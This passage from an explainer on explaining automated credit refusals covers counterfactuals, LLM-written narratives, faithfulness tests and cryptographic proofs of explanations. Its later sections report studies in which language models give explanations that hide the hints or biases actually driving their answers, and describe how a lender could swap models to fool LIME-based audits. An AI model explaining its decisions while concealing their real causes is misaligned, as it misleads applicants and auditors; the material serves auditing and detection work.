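The guarantee may also be narrow, because *Explaining, Fast and Slow* lets the released inputs vary only within a chosen distance of their original values. A lender that chose a small distance could guarantee the refusal only for applicants much like this one. If it allowed every possible value, the list might grow longer just to rule out combinations of values that no applicant could have.

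### Which form to use

| Purpose | Most suitable form | What it gives in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | All the minimal counterfactuals, including inputs the person cannot change | History; utilisation; delinquency and inquiries together |
| Changing the outcome | A few counterfactuals limited to realistic actions, with a safety margin | Lower utilisation, if it still works after retraining |
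| Checking the decision | A minimal sufficient reason | History, utilisation and either of the other two factors |

When counterfactuals are meant to help applicants correct their data, the lender should not limit the search to actions a person can take. Wachter and colleagues point out that the search can also ignore how inputs affect each other, because one record can be wrong while the rest are right. The lender should also list more than the nearest counterfactuals. If the credit bureau had mixed up two people's files, the late payment and the inquiries might both belong to someone else. Removing both would lead to approval, but an applicant told only about history and utilisation would have no reason to check them.

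An applicant who wants to change the outcome needs a counterfactual, with strict limits on what counts as an action. A sufficient reason is less helpful because it does not directly show the applicant what to change.

A reviewer can use a sufficient reason to decide which records to verify. If the history, utilisation and delinquency are all correct, the model would refuse whatever the inquiries were, so the reviewer need not check the inquiries. If the delinquency is wrong, the model might still refuse, because the inquiries may complete the other set.

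Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons also differ as evidence of discrimination. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race as well as their exam score, which showed that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction is independent of race. A sufficient reason that omits race is stronger evidence, because it proves that if the listed inputs stayed the same, changing race within the permitted range could not have altered the decision. One of those inputs, such as a postcode, could still be a proxy for race.

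## Using explanations written by language models

A table of Shapley values or a minimal sufficient reason means little to most applicants until someone puts it into words, and a lender with thousands of refusals may want a language model to do that. The lender can then check the text against the values it computed. A lender may also have a language model assess the applications and explain its own decisions. The lender then has only the decision and the text, so it must run experiments to find out what influenced the decision.

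### Putting computed explanations into words

The lender turns an attribution into text by giving a language model a prompt with the ranked factors, the applicant's details and instructions on length and style. Researchers call the result a narrative. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), over 90% of the people surveyed found narratives based on SHAP values convincing, which shows only that the narratives were plausible. In a credit-scoring test, however, readers also answered comprehension questions correctly more often with a narrative than with SHAP values alone.

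Language models differ greatly in how accurately they explain automated decisions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a model on German credit data and computed SHAP values for 100 applicants it refused. They gave five language models the top three factors for each applicant, the applicant's details and the averages for accepted applicants.

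| Language model | Top factors mentioned | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 98.3% | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.7% | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.0% | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

The most serious errors are about direction, meaning whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant. Even at 98% accuracy, about six of 300 factors would have the wrong direction, so up to six of the 100 applicants would have received a narrative containing such an error. GPT-4o mini averaged more than one of these errors per applicant.

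Most of these errors fit ordinary beliefs about credit. In the German data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Across the study's four datasets, 86% of direction errors presented a favourable factor as a reason for the adverse decision. A language model would probably make the opposite mistake with Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant, describing their old credit file as favourable when it counted against them.

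Some language models also invented causes when the computed factors did not seem to justify the decision. Given data on school pupils, two of them wrote that pupils who had never failed a class had faced challenges in the past. GPT-4o mini wrote that employees with outside job offers had few such offers, and suggested that this showed a lack of confidence.

Such errors can affect some groups more than others even if the language model ignores group membership. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the model gave the correct direction of the most important factor for 70% of men but only 37% of women. Removing the employee's sex from the prompt would not fix an error that depends on experience.

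Careful prompting is not enough to prevent these errors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the top four factors behind a credit score and the direction of each one's effect, and told it to avoid jargon and numerals. In a case they audited, the model reversed three of the four directions. They document only one such case, and the model had 2.7 billion parameters, but a lender might well choose a model of that size to keep costs down.

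Leaving out the attributions doesn't help either. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), language models ranked the factors behind credit decisions without seeing computed attributions, and their rankings only partly matched those of the credit models.

### Checking the text against the computed values

The lender can catch many of these errors by comparing each sentence with the computed values. Suppose it asks for a narrative based on the Shapley values in the loan example, and the language model writes four sentences:

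| Sentence | Computed value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your late payment counted most against you." | Delinquency: 3 points, ranked first | Correct |
| "Your short credit history came next." | History: 2 points, tied for third | Wrong rank |
| "Your active card use worked in your favour." | Utilisation: 2 points against the applicant | Wrong direction |
| "Your income was also low for this loan." | None | Invented cause |

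The narrative also drops the inquiries, which ranked second.

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built an early automatic grading system in *Explingo*. They gave GPT-4o each narrative with its SHAP values and a scoring guide, and had it grade the narrative as a whole. GPT-4o scored accuracy as 0 or 1 and completeness from 0 to 2, and the researchers also scored style and length. An organisation could hide any narrative that scored too low and show a chart instead.

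GPT-4o agreed with human graders about the accuracy of 96% of 50 narratives and caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers had used the same 50 narratives to adjust GPT-4o's instructions. In later tests, it marked every narrative in one dataset as inaccurate, perhaps because the narratives used words such as "larger" and it lacked the typical size for comparison.

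Newer systems leave less to the grader's judgement. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses a language model only to extract each factor's rank, direction and value from the narrative. Ordinary code then compares these with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for rewriting. In the best case, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of revision cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. Repeated rewriting is less risky than repeatedly recomputing an attribution because the SHAP values stay fixed, so the lender can't use the extra attempts to find more convenient reasons.

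Extraction can also go wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues used an extractor from a company that made none of the five narrators and did not show it the correct values. They checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

A comparison of ranks, directions and values can still miss an invented interpretation of a correct fact. "Your many recent inquiries suggest that you are in financial trouble" would pass, although the credit model only counted the inquiries. A perfect score means only that the text matches the attribution, which may misrepresent the credit model. For a short US refusal notice, the lender could avoid most of these problems by writing one approved phrase for each factor in advance. Language models are more useful for the longer explanations that European law requires.

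### When correcting a true reason does not help

An explanation can state only true reasons and still mislead the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a US family that applies for public housing. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

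The study therefore tests whether changing only the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. In the loan example, an explanation that cites only the delinquency fails this test, and one that cites only high utilisation passes. Twenty language models explained refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid. When a refusal had several grounds, explanations from the five frontier models passed 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. When a refusal had four or more separate reasons, the frontier models' average pass rate fell to 84%.

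Passing is a minimum requirement, because an explanation can cite the right facts and still recommend the wrong change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, the specific changes they recommended would have led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases.

Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rate of the weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points. In a test on three of these models, supplying the complete list of computed reasons worked best, with an average pass rate of 95%.

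The study also shows that how well a grader separates good explanations from bad ones depends on the question it is asked. Language models asked whether the stated reasons were correct could barely distinguish explanations that passed from those that failed. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge rated a passing explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time. A lender can check this more directly by running its own model on the changed application.

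### Why a self-explanation may not describe the decision

When a language model makes the decision itself, there is no table of computed values to compare with its explanation. The model writes text one small piece at a time, basing each piece on everything before it. If it gives the decision first, it computes the explanation afterwards, taking the decision as given. The explanation may describe well why lenders usually refuse such applications, even if something else caused this refusal.

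Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model reads it back and it can affect the decision. But the model still reads the application too, so an applicant's name or religion can influence which arguments it writes and how much weight it gives them, without appearing in any of them. For the pair of loan applications described in the first section, Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times and reached opposite conclusions.

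*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. A lender therefore has to test the particular model it uses on the kind of decision it makes.

### Adding a hint or changing an attribute

One test of whether an explanation is faithful needs no access to the model's internal calculations. Researchers ask the model a question, ask it again with a misleading hint added, and keep the cases where the answer changes to match the hint. The hint evidently influenced those answers, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

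*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and users often see only the answer. The answer acknowledged the hint in only about a third of cases. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning acknowledged it but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did.

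*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found similar results when it tested closed-source models on medical questions. Claude acknowledged the influence of hints in roughly half of cases. Lay participants rated all the models' explanations as about equally good, while physicians distinguished more between them.

Loan applications rarely contain such hints, so it is more realistic to change something about the applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 sample applications and propose attributes that might matter. They then used paired applications to test whether changing each attribute shifted the decisions in one direction more than chance would explain. They counted an influence as hidden if the model making the decisions cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

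Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points and usually did not cite sex. Three favoured applicants with good English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the method found 85% of them. It can only detect biases involving attributes that a person or a model proposes for testing. An edit may also change more than the intended attribute, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason.

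Researchers can also remove a factor the explanation cites to see whether the answer changes. (The next section covers similar deletion tests for attributions.) *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) did this for clinical decision support and found that only 19.2% of the symptoms and 31.8% of the anatomical findings it tested had driven the answer. Such figures may be too low, because when two findings support the same diagnosis, removing either one alone may not change the answer.

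### Comparing stated and measured influence

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) combine both directions in one score. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and still preferred the woman 70% of the time after they swapped the candidates' sexes, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

Their method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They run the original and each rewritten version 50 times. The measured influence of concept k is the average, over its alternative values c′, of:

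Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y | c′) × ln [ P(y | c′) / P(y) ]

Here P(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y to the original question, and P(y | c′) is the probability after the change. The result is 0 if the change does not affect the answers. The stated influence is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between this result and the stated influence across all concepts, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

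Suppose the lender has a language model assess the applicant in the loan example, and the model refuses the loan in 90% of runs. The figures below are invented.

| Concept changed | Refusals after the change | Measured influence | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 40% | 0.75 | 20% |
| Short history | 60% | 0.31 | 50% |
| Many inquiries | 80% | 0.04 | 60% |
| Past delinquency | 85% | 0.01 | 95% |

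For utilisation, the calculation is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. The correlation is −0.90 because the explanations most often cite the concepts that mattered least.

Matton and colleagues tested three models that are now old. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. Each set had only 30 questions, so the estimates are rough. For GPT-4o on the medical questions, the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.65.

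One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the greatest influence on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. In almost all of them, it cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less influence.

A model with a higher score can still give more harmful explanations. GPT-3.5 scored best on the bias questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o more often declined to choose between two people when the question mentioned their social identity, and its explanations then gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. A lender should therefore check which influences the explanations omit, as well as the overall score.

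### Predicting the model's other decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests based on hints will stop working as newer models become harder to mislead. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second language model, the predictor, sees one case and the decision, and predicts the decision for a real case that differs in one or two features. It then predicts again with the explanation. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

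(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 9/30, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from data on health, income and employment. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. Some errors were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same case. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have scored 77.8%, but the explanations scored only 35.6%.

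Even when explanations are good on average, an individual applicant can receive a bad one. For 5% to 15% of the predictions, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said its principle was not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which suggests that the models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But the substitutes scored 28% to 33%, about nine-tenths as much as the self-explanations, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply after seeing the same case and answer.

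### Whether necessary reasoning is more revealing

Arcuschin and colleagues cite work arguing that written reasoning is more trustworthy on hard tasks, because a model that cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps has to use those steps, and a reader can see them. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the written steps. In the hint study, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, far more often than the final answers did.

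In Arunkumar V's study, turning on reasoning also made explanations more useful, raising the pass rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. But those models were explaining decisions made by an external set of rules. The improvement suggests that they worked out the rules better, but it is not evidence about whether they describe their own decisions faithfully.

Studies of models' own decisions give the argument less support. Mayne and colleagues found that more reasoning improved models' scores only slightly. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared older models' step-by-step reasoning with explanations written after the answer. Both helped other language models predict the answers to related questions, and the step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of hidden biases in the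 loan decisions of a reasoning model and a similar model without the reasoning training.

Yes-or-no decisions like these probably require little written reasoning, so the results do not refute the argument for harder tasks. Even for those tasks, the argument applies only to the steps the model needs to write down. A model might have to add up an applicant's debts from several documents, and a reviewer could check the sum. But the applicant's religion could still affect whether the model treats the total as acceptable. The lender should give the reviewer the reasoning, but should not take the omission of a factor as evidence that it played no part.

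### Looking beyond the model's own account

Some researchers train language models to put internal information into words, including a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Mayne and colleagues cite several such projects and suggest that the training could make self-explanations more faithful, but they did not test this. Text produced from activations could also be fluent and wrong, so it would need the same checks as a self-explanation. If it named religion as an influence, for example, the lender should change the applicant's religion in the input and see whether the decisions shift. Lenders that use a language model through another company's interface usually cannot see its activations.

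Lenders can still treat the language model as a black box and compute attributions for it. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this with SHAP and checks the model's self-explanations against the results. If a self-explanation disagrees with SHAP, the lender cannot assume that SHAP is right, because SHAP has the weaknesses described earlier. The lender should test the disputed factor directly by changing it and rerunning the model enough times to separate the factor's effect from random variation in the model's answers.

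## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The lender can test attributions and named reasons by changing some inputs, rerunning the model and checking whether the score moves as the explanation implies. (Self-explanations need the tests in the previous section.) Researchers have proposed many versions of this test. These change different inputs and use different criteria for a good result, so the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

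### Testing the numbers in an attribution

The simplest test checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some methods pass trivially because they are designed to. The Shapley values in the loan example pass, since 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, but an attribution that gave all 9.5 points to the delinquency would also pass.

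Infidelity is a stricter test that compares the attribution with the effects of many different changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as:

INFD = E<sub>I</sub> [ ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

In this formula, x is the applicant, I is a random change to the inputs, φ is the list of attributions and f is the score. The product I·φ is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better.

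In the loan example, each factor equals 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not, and the change I sets some of the factors to 0. The table compares the Shapley values with an attribution that gives each factor the full effect of correcting it alone.

| Changes tested | Infidelity of the Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | Infidelity of the single-correction effects (4, 4, 3, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 2 | 0 |
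| All 16 combinations, equally weighted | 2 | 4 |

When the lender corrects one factor at a time, the Shapley values understate the effects of history and utilisation by 2 points each, and the alternative is right. When the lender tries every combination, the alternative predicts that correcting history and utilisation together will lower the score by 8 points, but it falls by only 4. No set of four numbers gives an infidelity below 1.2 on this second version, because adding separate numbers can't reproduce a joint effect. If the lender treats history and utilisation as one factor worth 4 points and always changes them together, the infidelity is zero.

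Yeh and colleagues show that several popular methods, including gradients and Shapley values, each have the lowest possible infidelity for a particular choice of changes. A low score is therefore weak evidence if the lender picked the changes to suit its method.

Other tests use a correlation, such as the Faithfulness Estimate in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). It correlates the attributions with the changes in the prediction when a program alters the inputs, and ranges from −1 to 1. If the lender corrects the four loan factors one at a time, the exact Shapley values have a correlation of −0.75 with the changes in the score, because history and utilisation have the smallest Shapley values but the largest individual effects. This is close to the worst possible result, even though the lender calculated the values correctly.

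### Testing the factors named in a notice

A US refusal notice names factors without giving numbers, so the lender needs to test the choice of factors. Two common tests come from a 2020 benchmark for text models by DeYoung and colleagues. Shanklin and colleagues write them as:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x<sup>R</sup>)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x<sup>∖R</sup>)

Here s is the score and R is the set of named factors. The altered application x<sup>R</sup> keeps the applicant's values for the named factors and, in the loan example, takes the reference values for the rest. The application x<sup>∖R</sup> does the opposite. An explanation matches the model better when its sufficiency score is low, meaning that the named factors alone nearly reproduce the applicant's score, and its comprehensiveness score is high, meaning that the applicant's score falls a long way without them.

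The applicant scores 3.5, and the reference case is the strong applicant who scores −6. The table gives the results in log-odds for three possible notices.

| Factors named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | −0.5 | 4.0 | −2 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | −3 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 7.0 |
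| History and utilisation | −2 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 |

Delinquency and inquiries, the pair chosen using Shapley values, do best on sufficiency, while utilisation and delinquency do best on comprehensiveness. High utilisation adds nothing unless the history is also short, so keeping it without the history wastes one of the two places in the notice. Removing it, however, eliminates the whole 4-point joint effect. DeYoung and colleagues used probabilities, but converting the scores would not change either ranking, because each test makes only one comparison.

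A notice that names two factors at random is a useful baseline. The six possible pairs have an average comprehensiveness of 6.1, so the Shapley notice, at 5.5, does worse than this baseline, but it has the best sufficiency of the six.

Checking only whether the decision changes would not distinguish the notices. Removing any of the six pairs of factors leads to approval, and no pair produces a refusal by itself, since both minimal sufficient reasons contain three factors. The lender also has to fix the length of the notice before testing, because a notice that names all four factors gets a perfect result on both tests.

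### Why the tests disagree and how to choose

Shanklin and colleagues propose a framework in which every test of this kind consists of three choices:

Faithfulness = A<sub>ω∼ν</sub> [ ℓ(ω) ]

The distribution ν determines which altered applications ω the tester compares with the original. The rule ℓ determines what counts as agreement in each comparison, and A combines the results into one number. The paper rewrites eight published tests in this form, including these four:

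| Test | Comparison | Agreement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered applications | Small gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Applications with random sets of inputs replaced, all the same size | Larger predicted changes go with larger actual ones | Correlation |
| Sufficiency | The application with only the named factors kept | The score stays high | Single result |
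| Comprehensiveness | The application with the named factors replaced | The score falls a lot | Single result |

The conflicts can occur even with an ordinary model. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs in which adding an input never lowers the score. They give three attributions for one case, and infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one first.

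Shanklin and colleagues argue that the requirement to be accurate is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation means, so no single test is the proper measure of faithfulness. "Utilisation and delinquency" could mean that the refusal depended on those factors, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those factors were enough to support it, which sufficiency tests. More precise measurement cannot settle which reading is right.

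The paper suggests three ways to justify a choice: by the form of the explanation and what it has to explain, by the rules on what it must disclose, and by the purpose of disclosing it.

The lender's notice contains no numbers, so infidelity would test something the applicant never receives. Under Regulation B's official interpretation, a creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The notice should also help the applicant find errors, so it needs to include the factors the refusal depended on. These points favour comprehensiveness. A reviewer who has verified two records and wants to know whether they support the refusal would learn more from a sufficiency test.

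History and delinquency also score 7.0 on comprehensiveness, so the lender still cannot use the test to decide which of the two interacting factors, history or utilisation, to name. If the lender names utilisation but the credit bureau's mistake is in the history, the applicant has no reason to check the history. Treating history and utilisation as one factor would avoid this.

The framework makes the lender's choices visible, but a lender could still justify a test after seeing that its preferred notice passed it. The lender should therefore choose and justify the test before seeing any results.

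### Testing stability

Yeh and colleagues also define a measure of how much an explanation changes when the inputs change slightly, called max-sensitivity:

SENS = max<sub>‖y − x‖ ≤ r</sub> ‖ Φ(y) − Φ(x) ‖

Here Φ(x) is the list of attributions for the applicant, Φ(y) is the list for a slightly altered application, and r limits how different the two applications can be. In practice, a program samples many altered applications and reports the largest change it finds.

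Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that is the same for everybody has a perfect max-sensitivity of zero but is useless. Stability is therefore only worth having in an explanation that also does well on faithfulness. In most of their experiments, averaging explanations over slightly altered copies of a case improved both, lowering sensitivity and infidelity.

An explanation that changes sharply after a small change in the input can also be accurate. Suppose the model treats utilisation above 50% as high, and the applicant is at 51%. At 49% the score would fall from 3.5 to −0.5 and the lender would approve the loan, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. The lender should check whether the score jumped before it blames the explanation method.

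To test stability under resampling, the lender repeats the whole calculation with new random draws and records how often the notice names the same factors in the same order. It should compare the notices, not just the attribution values, because Hwang and colleagues found that small changes in the values can reorder the factors. If 20 runs all agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If 60 runs all agree, the limit falls to about 5%.

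For some neural networks, the lender may be able to avoid resampling. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm that calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for the exact SHAP values and narrows them as it runs. Once the lower limits for two factors are above the upper limits for all the others, the lender knows which two to name and can stop the algorithm. The method handles much larger problems than earlier exact methods, but the paper describes it as a first step.

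### Randomising what the model has learned

An explanation can look sensible and be stable because it hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are attributions for images that highlight the pixels that mattered.

In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. At each stage, they generated explanation maps for the same images and measured how similar these were to the original maps. If a method explains what the network has learned, its maps should change a lot. The maps from gradients and GradCAM did change a lot, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines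 the objects in a picture without using any model.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a properly trained one. A lender could run the same test by shuffling the repayment records of past borrowers, training a second model on them and producing notices for the same applicants from both models. If the notices were largely the same, they would not be describing what the real model had learned about repayment. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that researchers have reported this test only for attributions, but that it could work for any type of explanation if the similarity between two explanations can be measured.

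Signs matter in these comparisons. After randomisation, integrated gradients still produced maps in which the researchers could make out the original bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched. A lender should compare signed values because its notice depends on whether a factor counted for or against the applicant.

Failing one of these tests is a warning, but passing is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that random noise can get an excellent result, because one set of noise does not resemble another. It also shows that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore the grass in a photograph, the grass stays irrelevant after the upper layers are randomised, and a faithful explanation should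 still treat it as irrelevant. Guided Backpropagation did badly under randomisation but clearly beat gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images designed with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this modified test. The lender should therefore run these tests on its own data and use them to reject methods that ignore the model, not to rank the rest.

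### When the altered inputs are unrealistic

Measuring infidelity, sufficiency or comprehensiveness requires running the model on altered cases. If these cases are unlike anything in the training data, the score may change because the input is unusual, not because the altered factor mattered.

The distortion can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from testing the first classifier on a kind of image it had not been trained on, rather than from the loss of useful information.

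Their remedy is called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. To apply it to credit data, the lender would follow these steps:

1. Compute attributions for every past borrower.
2. Replace each borrower's highest-ranked inputs, say the top 30%, with an uninformative value such as the average.
3. Train new models on the altered records and measure how much accuracy falls.
4. Repeat with inputs chosen at random, and with different percentages.

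Removing the inputs that a good attribution method ranks as most important should reduce the model's accuracy more than removing inputs at random. In the image experiments, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random choice. Two methods that combined many noisy estimates did much better.

Retraining can hide an input's importance. If two inputs carry the same information, removing one may have no effect, because the new model can use the other. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied the procedure to tabular data and found little sign that removing the most important inputs first made accuracy fall faster. The paper suggests that combinations of other inputs may have replaced the missing ones.

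The new model may also learn from the pattern of removals. If the lender blanked the delinquency field mostly for people who had defaulted, a blank would itself predict default. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates so that the model cannot detect which values were removed.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that the result of a removal test can depend more on the shape of the removed area than on whether the explanation is right. On bird photographs, retrained models were 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons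 with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD.

For a single refusal, retraining has a more basic limitation, because the new model is not the one that refused the applicant. Retraining can show that other models perform adequately without utilisation, but not that the original model made no use of it. The lender should use retraining to choose an explanation method and test individual notices on the original model.

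To keep those tests realistic, the lender can replace linked inputs together, using the same groups as for its attributions. It can also take all the replacement values for a group from one real applicant instead of combining averages. Repeating the test with several applicants would show whether the result depends on one of them.

### When the provider wants a particular result

So far, the lender has been trying to find out what its model does, but a lender may prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a provider can manipulate explanations. One is to swap in a different model for certain inputs, for which the paper cites Slack and colleagues (2020).

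Suppose a lender's program refuses people from certain postcodes, but only when the stated utilisation equals the card balance divided by the limit. Every genuine application meets this condition. Most of the altered copies that LIME creates do not, because LIME changes the three numbers separately. For those copies, the program uses a second model that ignores postcodes, so LIME reports that postcodes had no influence. Infidelity and the other tests would confirm this false explanation if they used similar copies. An auditor could uncover the trick by changing only the postcode on genuine applications, which keeps the three card figures consistent.

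A lender can also influence which reasons the notice gives without changing the model. In the loan example, the reasons depend on the reference case and on whether the lender divides up the log-odds or the probability. A lender that knew its utilisation data were unreliable could make these choices so that the notice listed only the delinquency and the inquiries, and anyone who repeated the calculation would find no error.

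Yadav and colleagues take this concern from a 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues, which concluded that post-hoc explanations are "highly problematic in an adversarial context". Günther and colleagues mention later work in which developers build the model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless.

An outsider has little chance of detecting this from the explanations. One method is a consistency check, which looks for two explanations that contradict each other or an explanation that contradicts another decision. A refused applicant has only one decision and one explanation, and so has nothing to compare. Yadav and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, report that the task is hard even for auditors.

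Explanations are hard to test partly because a local explanation covers only cases close to the applicant's. If each explanation applies to one applicant in 100,000 and an auditor has 10,000 decisions, about 90% of the explanations would apply to no other case the auditor has. Auditors therefore need to be able to run the model themselves, with some assurance that it is the one the lender uses.

### Proving that the lender computed the explanation as declared

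Cryptography can provide some of this assurance without revealing the model. In the ExpProof system, the lender first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The lender can commit to the explanation method's settings in the same way. For each application, it then supplies the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the lender ran the declared method on the committed model and reveals nothing else about the weights.

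LIME depends on random samples, so a dishonest lender might try many samples and keep the most convenient result. ExpProof prevents this by combining a random number the lender committed to beforehand with one the applicant supplies. The proof covers each sampled case, the model's output for it, and the final fitting step. For that step, it verifies that the solution is close to the best possible one, which takes less work than solving the problem again.

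With standard LIME on small neural networks, creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A more elaborate version, which first looks for the nearest case with a different outcome, took nearly five minutes per proof. These times seem acceptable for a loan decision, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had only five or six trees. Proofs for a bank's real model could take far longer.

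Such proofs are not yet practical for the largest language models. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers a simpler kind, which proves only that an output came from a particular model. Researchers have demonstrated it on small models, but none of the four vendors in the study offered it. The paper estimates that for frontier models, the extra time and computation would be orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable.

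A valid proof rules out some kinds of cheating, but the explanation may still be poor:

| The proof secures | The proof does not secure |
|---|---|
| The lender used the same model for every applicant | The model is fair or accurate |
| The decision and the explanation came from that model | The explanation is faithful, stable or informative |
| The lender ran the declared method with the declared settings | The method and settings suit the purpose |
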